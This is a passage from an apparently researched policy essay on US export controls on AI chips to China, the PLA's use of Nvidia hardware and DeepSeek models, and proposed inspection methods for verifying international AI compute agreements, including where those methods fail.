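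Other notices don't name a chip. According to The Wire China, several universities asked for servers with processors that "match" Nvidia's specifications. WireScreen found that military units often wanted Nvidia chips inside servers from approved Chinese brands such as Sugon or Inspur, so the purchase would look domestic. A search for Nvidia's product names would miss any of these notices that didn't name the chip. A study of Nvidia chips also leaves out the PLA's use of Huawei chips. Reuters found evidence of that use in procurement notices and patents, according to the Taipei Times (2025).

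Rented computing may be a larger omission. The PLA's logistics force awarded Paratera, a listed Chinese company, a contract worth 20 million yuan (about $2.8 million) for GPU time. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, that would buy 1.4 million hours, enough to run 160 chips nonstop for a year. Through this one contract, the military could use nearly three times as many chips as C4ADS counted, without buying any hardware.

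### DeepSeek and the PLA

In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations. The official said the company's name appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the PLA and its suppliers, according to NDTV's *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*. Reuters could not verify the records, and China's foreign and commerce ministries did not respond. DeepSeek and the Chinese defense ministry also did not answer a later Reuters request about military uses of AI.

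The procurement records support part of the accusation. In August 2025, for example, a PLA unit sought a system that used a DeepSeek model for translation, flight path analysis and comparing images, which is good evidence that the PLA wants the model. But the records can't establish the official's claim that DeepSeek's support went "above and beyond" open access. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so a military contractor can install one without the company's help or knowledge.

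In November 2026, two committees of the US House of Representatives cited a notice that specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, where personnel practice attacking and defending computer systems. According to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), the committees did not identify a live operation in which the Chinese military had used the model.

### The argument from general-purpose computing

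In all these cases, what is known about purpose comes from something the buyer wrote or an official said. The argument that a monitor could not have learned it by watching the hardware has three premises:

1. The same chips can run civilian and military programs.
2. Outside signals show how much computing takes place and when, but not its content.
3. Someone can copy a model trained for civilian use and put it to military use elsewhere.

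If all three are true, outside observation can't establish that a group of chips serves only civilian purposes. The first two are about what the chips are doing now, and the third is about what happens to the results.

A hypothetical Chinese university has 64 H200s in eight servers. A weather group uses them during the day to train a model that predicts storms, and a weapons group uses them at night to train a model that predicts the flow of air and heat around a missile. Both groups study moving fluids and may use some of the same software.

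| Evidence | What a monitor would learn |
|---|---|
| Purchase notice | The university wanted 64 H200s for "atmospheric research" |
| Satellite image | Little, because eight servers fit in a room of an ordinary building |
| Location check | The chips are on campus |
| Electricity readings | The chips are busy day and night, perhaps with training |
| University's job records | Which account used which chips, and for how long |

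Only the job records, which the university keeps, distinguish the two groups. Like a cloud provider's bills, those records would not show what the programs did.

### Special software

Hashcat is a good objection to the idea that military and civilian programs look alike, because if a cyber unit were running it on A100s around the clock, the purpose would be fairly plain. But security consultants also use it to test their clients' passwords, so a monitor would need to know who the user was as well as which program was running. In this case, the information about the program came from the tender.

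Much military work doesn't need unusual software. The laboratory that requested 16 H100s planned to use models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, which ordinary companies also use. When military and civilian users run the same models on the same chips, only their data and the questions they ask distinguish their work.

### The owner, the site and the staff

A monitor usually has more than a meter reading, such as the building's location or its owner. Military use is much more likely if the building is on a missile base or the owner is a weapons laboratory. This is strong evidence, but it can mislead in both directions. A military owner may be doing medical research. Reuters' *How Chinese entities are already using Nvidia's powerful H200 AI chips* reports that the PLA Air Force Medical University sought eight H200s in August 2025 for medical AI and biosurveillance (watching for outbreaks of disease).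 A weapons group, meanwhile, may rent computing time from a commercial provider such as Paratera.

The Seven Sons also do both civilian and military work. The Wire China reports that in 2019, between 13 and 26 percent of employed graduates from six of the seven worked for defense contractors. These figures suggest that much of the universities' work is civilian, though they don't measure how the universities use their chips. Civilian and military work are just as hard to separate among companies. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* examined 338 suppliers of AI-related goods and services to the PLA and found that nearly three-quarters reported no state ownership.

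People can reveal a chip's purpose when the hardware doesn't. TechNode reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia and use them for inference. This is known only because people familiar with the plan told Bloomberg. An informant in the imaginary university's weapons group could settle the question in one conversation. Observing staff from a distance is less conclusive. The House committees reported that people associated with a military cyber unit had repeatedly visited the headquarters of Zhipu, another Chinese AI developer. The committees had "moderate confidence" that this indicated a channel between the two, but did not say what the visitors discussed.

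These objections show that a monitor can sometimes prove military use, especially with help from documents or insiders, but proving that there is none is much harder. One leaked contract would be enough to show that the weapons group used the cluster, but a monitor who finds no such contract can't conclude that only the weather group did.

### Copying a model

Even if an inspector watched every job for a year and confirmed that the university had trained only a weather model, an air force could still copy the finished model and use it to plan missions. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that people can download, adapt and rename a model, and that tracing the versions made from it is far harder than locating equipment.

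The new user still needs chips to run the model, but for many uses there would be too few to notice. A model with 70 billion parameters, like the larger of the two that the PLA laboratory wanted to use, takes up 140 gigabytes if each parameter is a 16-bit number. Two H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, can hold it. Serving thousands of officers at once would take many more chips, but a small intelligence office could run its copy on one server.

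A developer that keeps its model's weights private has more control over who uses the model, because customers have to send their requests to its computers. It can check accounts and cut off a military user. It loses that control if someone steals the weights or it hands them over, and DeepSeek has no such control over models whose weights it has published.

### Restricting countries and companies

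US rules on end use forbid military work with exported chips, but BIS can seldom observe the work. It therefore relies heavily on facts it can check before a sale, such as where a buyer has its headquarters and whether its name is on a list. The license requirement for China is broad, so a university's weather group would need permission for its H200s even if the university had no weapons group.

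The Entity List works in a similar way for whole organizations. All the Seven Sons are on it, and the policy is to refuse licenses for exports to them from the United States. Kevin Wolf, an export controls lawyer, told The Wire China that this applies to "a toothbrush or server". The universities can still legally buy some foreign-made Nvidia products that fall below the technical limits. In 2023, CSET analysts counted at least 27 Nvidia products that needed no license for sale in China.

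Politics also affects which companies are listed. An interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List in 2025, but BIS had not added them by June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (2026). Sources attributed the delay to fear of escalating tensions with Beijing. BIS also left off dozens of companies that officials had identified as selling restricted chips to Chinese universities.

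The January 2026 rule on H200s relies more on the buyer's stated purpose, because exporters must certify that the chips will not serve military ends. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, has cited DeepSeek to argue that this requirement is too weak. In a letter described in *Moolenaar* (2026), he said that Nvidia had given DeepSeek extensive technical support and that the PLA later put DeepSeek's model into its own systems. He wants strict enforcement even if it stops H200 exports to China. A company could sign the certificate honestly, then train and publish a commercial model that the PLA downloads.

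Much of the burden of such broad rules falls on civilian researchers. Reuters reviewed more than 100 tenders and academic papers and found that dozens of Chinese universities and institutes had bought or tried to buy H200s. One group had used four to train a model that detects AI-generated images. The number of advanced chips a university has affects its research and its ability to recruit, and a professor in Beijing advertises that his laboratory has eight. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington accused the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security" to blacklist Chinese companies.

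McFaul and Bresnick defend broad limits by arguing that China's best models come from commercial laboratories and the PLA adopts them, so slowing civilian developers also slows the military. The argument is much stronger for large training clusters than for small purchases. China's domestic production could easily cover every military request described here, as Nvidia contends, and a laboratory that needs only 16 H100s may well find them on the gray market. A developer that needs 100,000 is much easier to stop, but most of its work with them might have been civilian.

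## Proposed inspections under an international agreement

In the example of the university with 64 H200s, only the job records showed which group was using the chips. No export rule gives foreign inspectors a general right to read such records, but a government could grant that right under an international agreement. Researchers have worked out much of what inspectors would do with this access. Most of these researchers want to limit the development of very powerful AI models rather than keep chips from an army, but the inspectors they propose would need to answer the same four questions about hardware.

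Three proposals cover most of the subject. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* surveys dozens of methods and estimates how soon each could be ready. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, written mostly by researchers at RAND, deals with work that occupies thousands of chips for several months. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They believe that AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction, so their treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek used about three times that many to train its V3 model. They acknowledge that governments currently lack the will to sign such a treaty.

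### Declaring and counting chips

Under the draft treaty, a government has 120 days to bring every cluster of more than 16 H100e (about $500,000 of chips in 2025) into a declared facility. It must also provide a register of each chip's location, type and, where available, serial number, and update it every 90 days. It must give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors have certified its destruction, so that an owner can't report chips as scrapped and ship them elsewhere.

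Inspectors then compare the register with production records. Scher and colleagues propose monitoring the plants that make dies and HBM, as well as packaging and server assembly, and halting production wherever monitoring isn't possible. That is realistic for new chips because fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones.

Chips already sold are harder to trace, though the makers' records would help. If Nvidia's records showed 1.2 million chips sold to buyers in a country that declared one million, that country's government would have to explain the other 200,000. If chips had been smuggled out of the first buyer's country, perhaps Malaysia, inspectors would find a shortfall there but would not learn where the chips had gone. For Huawei's chips, inspectors would need records that the company has never published.

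Inspectors would next visit the sites and check a random sample of chips, as they could have done with Megaspeed's. Suppose a register lists one million chips and 50,000 of them, or 5 percent, are missing. If an inspector asks to see 60, the chance that all 60 are present is 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6 percent, so the inspector will find at least one missing about 95 percent of the time. The size of the register hardly affects this result if the missing share stays the same. But to have the same chance of detecting a loss of only 5,000 chips from this register, the inspector would have to check about 600.

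### Chips that nobody declares

This check fails if the register is incomplete, as it would have at Megaspeed, where Nvidia's list was incomplete. Suppose the government in the example owns 1.2 million chips but declares only one million, all of them where it says they are. The inspector would find nothing wrong even after checking every declared chip.

Production records are the main protection against this, but a small percentage error in them amounts to a lot of computing power. A 3 percent error in the world total for the end of 2025 would be about 600,000 H100 equivalents.

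Far fewer chips than that could be enough to violate the draft treaty. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. The table extends their calculation to larger clusters, assuming the same efficiency, and adds their judgment of how easy clusters of each size are to find.

| H100s in a cluster | How easy to find | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
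| 16 | No duty to declare | 2 years |
| 100 | Quite difficult below this size | 4 months |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 28 hours |
| 100,000 | Easy | 3 hours |

A site with 1,000 H100s is hard to recognize from outside, yet it could complete a banned training run in under two weeks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for buildings. Once a chip is no longer tracked, it is hard to find because it looks like any other computer equipment from a distance.

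The RAND-led proposal aims to detect projects on the scale of 2,000 H100s running for two months. Such a project would perform about 10²⁵ operations, ten times the draft treaty's limit, and would be easier to detect than one at that limit because it would involve more hardware and people.

Several small sites could also train one model together. The draft treaty counts linked chips as a single cluster, but inspectors would still have to discover the link. The treaty also bans research into training methods that would work outside monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues concede that this ban is drastic, and such research needs little equipment that an inspector could look for.

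### Accounting for chip time

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can investigate how the chips have been used. In the usual approach, the operator lists every job and the chip-hours it used, and inspectors check that the unlisted chip-hours are too few for a banned job.

A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. At the computing speed per chip that Scher and colleagues assume, a run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 280,000 chip-hours, or 4 percent of the month's total. The site's records of chip-hours therefore have to be accurate to within 4 percent for inspectors to detect such a run, and to within 0.4 percent at a site with 100,000 chips.

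Electricity readings are too imprecise for this, since even the best-informed monitor in the Malaysian example could overlook a missing tenth of the chips. Developers also often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run that needs 10²⁵ operations may use 1.5 × 10²⁵. A dishonest operator could claim to have repeated calculations and use that computing time for something else.

### Saved records and re-running

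Inspectors can learn more about a training run by repeating part of it. Training adjusts the model's weights slightly at each of many steps, and developers save the weights at intervals in case a machine fails. Under these proposals they would also keep the data, the settings and the random seed (a number that fixes the random choices), so that inspectors could repeat any part of the run.

Suppose a training run took 100,000 steps and the developer saved the model every 1,000 steps, dividing the run into 100 intervals. The developer first gives the inspectors a hash of each saved state, a short code calculated from the file that changes if the file is altered. The inspectors choose ten intervals at random. For each one, they load the starting state, repeat the 1,000 steps and compare the result with the next saved state. If the developer had invented 30 of the intervals, perhaps to hide time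 spent on a secret project, the sample would have a 98% chance of including at least one of them. The check would use a tenth of the computing of the original run.

Passing this test is good evidence, but not proof, that the declared run took place, and it lets inspectors examine the model and its data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that a developer might be able to pass with fake records of a run that never happened, and it lists better tests for such fakes as an unsolved problem.

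A more basic difficulty is that computers don't always give the same answer twice. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) describes an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, in which a model answered one prompt 1,000 times with deliberate randomness switched off. It produced 80 different answers, which first diverged at the 103rd token, or word fragment. The answers differed because the results of a calculation varied with the load on the server. Changes to the software made all 1,000 answers identical, but a different GPU or software version can still change the result.

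For inspectors to repeat a chatbot's answers exactly, its operator would need to keep a lot of information. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) lists items such as the driver version, the number of GPUs and the other requests the server was processing in the same batch. Even a complete record doesn't guarantee an exact match.

In *OVIG* (2026), a committee repeats intervals of a training run on its own hardware. Honest results may differ slightly, so inspectors have to allow a margin of error, which a cheating developer could exploit. *OPEN-1B* (2026) is designed to produce training results that match bit for bit. It also keeps the training data in the same order on clusters of different sizes, which would help inspectors because their facility would be much smaller than the developer's. But a single operation that isn't exactly reproducible can prevent results from matching on chips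 from different makers, which would be a problem for an American inspector re-running a Huawei job on Nvidia hardware.

### Watching the network

Re-running jobs checks only those the operator has listed. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device designed to catch unlisted jobs by monitoring every cable between a data center and the outside world. The device hashes the traffic and sends inspectors only the hashes, while the operator stores the traffic itself. Months later, inspectors can pick hashes at random and require the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility, which checks it against the declared jobs. If the operator had misreported 0.1 percent of the records, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of detecting it, regardless of the amount of traffic.

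A secret training run could still take place inside the building. The device is meant to stop anyone from sending the results out unnoticed, but it depends on guards to make sure no other cable, radio or hard drive carries them out. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months, but so far the device exists only as a specification and a feasibility study and has not been tested.

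Another, cruder method requires no access to code. Inspectors could divide a data center into pods of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each pod and slow ones between them. Sending a chatbot's text takes very little capacity, but pods that train a model together must exchange huge updates. For a model with 70 billion parameters, one exchange might be 140 gigabytes and would take 19 minutes over a one-gigabit-per-second link, while an ordinary training cluster completes a whole step in about a second.

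*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes limiting the data links between pods of chips as one of the best options if governments need a verification method soon. Training methods that exchange updates less often would make the limits less effective. The limits also suit the draft treaty poorly, because a single pod of 128 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in three months without any outside link.

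### How soon the methods could be ready

The estimates in the middle column come from the same survey and are now about two years old.

| Method | Estimated time to prepare | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips and owners | Under 1 year | No international register |
| Counting chips at declared sites | Under 1 year | Usable now |
| Cameras and guarded exits | Under 2 years | Familiar from nuclear and missile treaties |
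| Location by reply time | 2–4 years | Nvidia software in use, with little public testing |
| Records of training runs | Under 1 year | Research projects on exact replay |
| Re-running samples | 1–5 years | Research projects |
| Slow links between pods | Under 1 year | Possible with existing equipment |
| Tamper-proof monitoring hardware | 2–5 years | Still in development |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) agrees that officials could begin physical inspections now, but notes that inspections take a lot of labor and can't provide continuous monitoring. The methods that are ready are mostly for counting and locating chips. Methods for finding out what the chips are doing need more work, unless a government lets inspectors read its code.

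### The comparison with uranium

Many of the proposed inspection methods come from nuclear arms control. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared facilities with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. A 1987 missile treaty let American and Soviet inspectors wait outside certain factories for 13 years, weigh any departing vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile, and in some cases x-ray it. Registers, seals, guarded exits and surprise visits would work for chips too. It also helps that chips come from a handful of plants and become outdated within a few years, so a country that left an agreement would soon need new ones.

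Uranium is easier to inspect than AI chips because its most important property, enrichment, is physical and can be measured with instruments. Most power reactors use fuel with less than 5 percent uranium-235, while weapons typically use around 90 percent. Inspectors can also wipe surfaces in a building and test the dust for particles that reveal past work. An H200 chip carries no such trace of the models it has trained. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that arms control relies on measurements experts can check against objective standards, and that nobody has an equivalent test for whether an AI system will cause harm.

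A limit on training operations is a substitute for such a test, and it goes out of date. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, whereas the amount of uranium needed for a bomb doesn't fall in this way. After two years, a model that once took 10²⁴ operations to train would take about a ninth as many, and 16 H100s could train it in less than three months.

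Even the IAEA doesn't rely on its own inspectors alone. It has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies.

### Secrets and tampering

To re-run a job, inspectors need the model's weights and code, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes a small data center guarded by both sides. The inspecting side supplies and protects the chips so that it can trust the results. The inspected side controls everything that leaves the building, including radio signals and the contents of staff members' pockets, and might let out only a "pass" or "fail". The arrangement seems workable, but the paper listed building such a center among the tasks still to be done.

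Inspections are harder to agree on at military sites. The draft treaty would allow fewer foreign inspectors and more automatic monitoring at sensitive facilities. Militaries are unlikely to accept much more, but the arrangement could leave the weakest checks where military use is most likely.

Each side also has reason to fear tampering. An owner could alter a chip to make it report false information, and an inspector's device could contain a hidden transmitter. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* is skeptical of security features built into AI chips, because individual researchers with small budgets have broken similar features from leading companies. Owners often can't repair a hardware flaw, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Separate monitoring devices that both sides can take apart are easier to trust. In the design by Cankaya and colleagues,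 a splitter in the optical fiber gives the operator a copy of everything the inspectors receive, so the operator can confirm that they receive only hashes.

The search for undeclared chips is probably the weakest check in these proposals, and so the one a state that wants to cheat would try to exploit. The best remedy may be for inspectors to interview AI developers' staff and protect any who report a violation. Many people can know about a large project. OpenAI credited 287 contributors for GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 for Gemini. But a government could choose a small, loyal team, and as AI takes over more of the engineering, fewer people need to know about a project.

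### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China are far from accepting any of these proposals. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead and that he was "not looking to open it up".

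The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), China's state news agency reported only that Xi had called for the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control. Udinmwen points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side explained how this would work.

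None of these accounts mentions chip registers, inspections or any other form of verification. A promise about military decisions would also be unusually hard to verify, because counting chips or repeating a training run would not reveal who gave an order.

Export controls could provide some practice for inspections before an agreement is reached. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests using exported chips to try out methods that a later agreement could adopt. One is a live video tour of a data center in which the auditor directs the camera. BIS audits of cloud companies abroad would be an obvious place to start.
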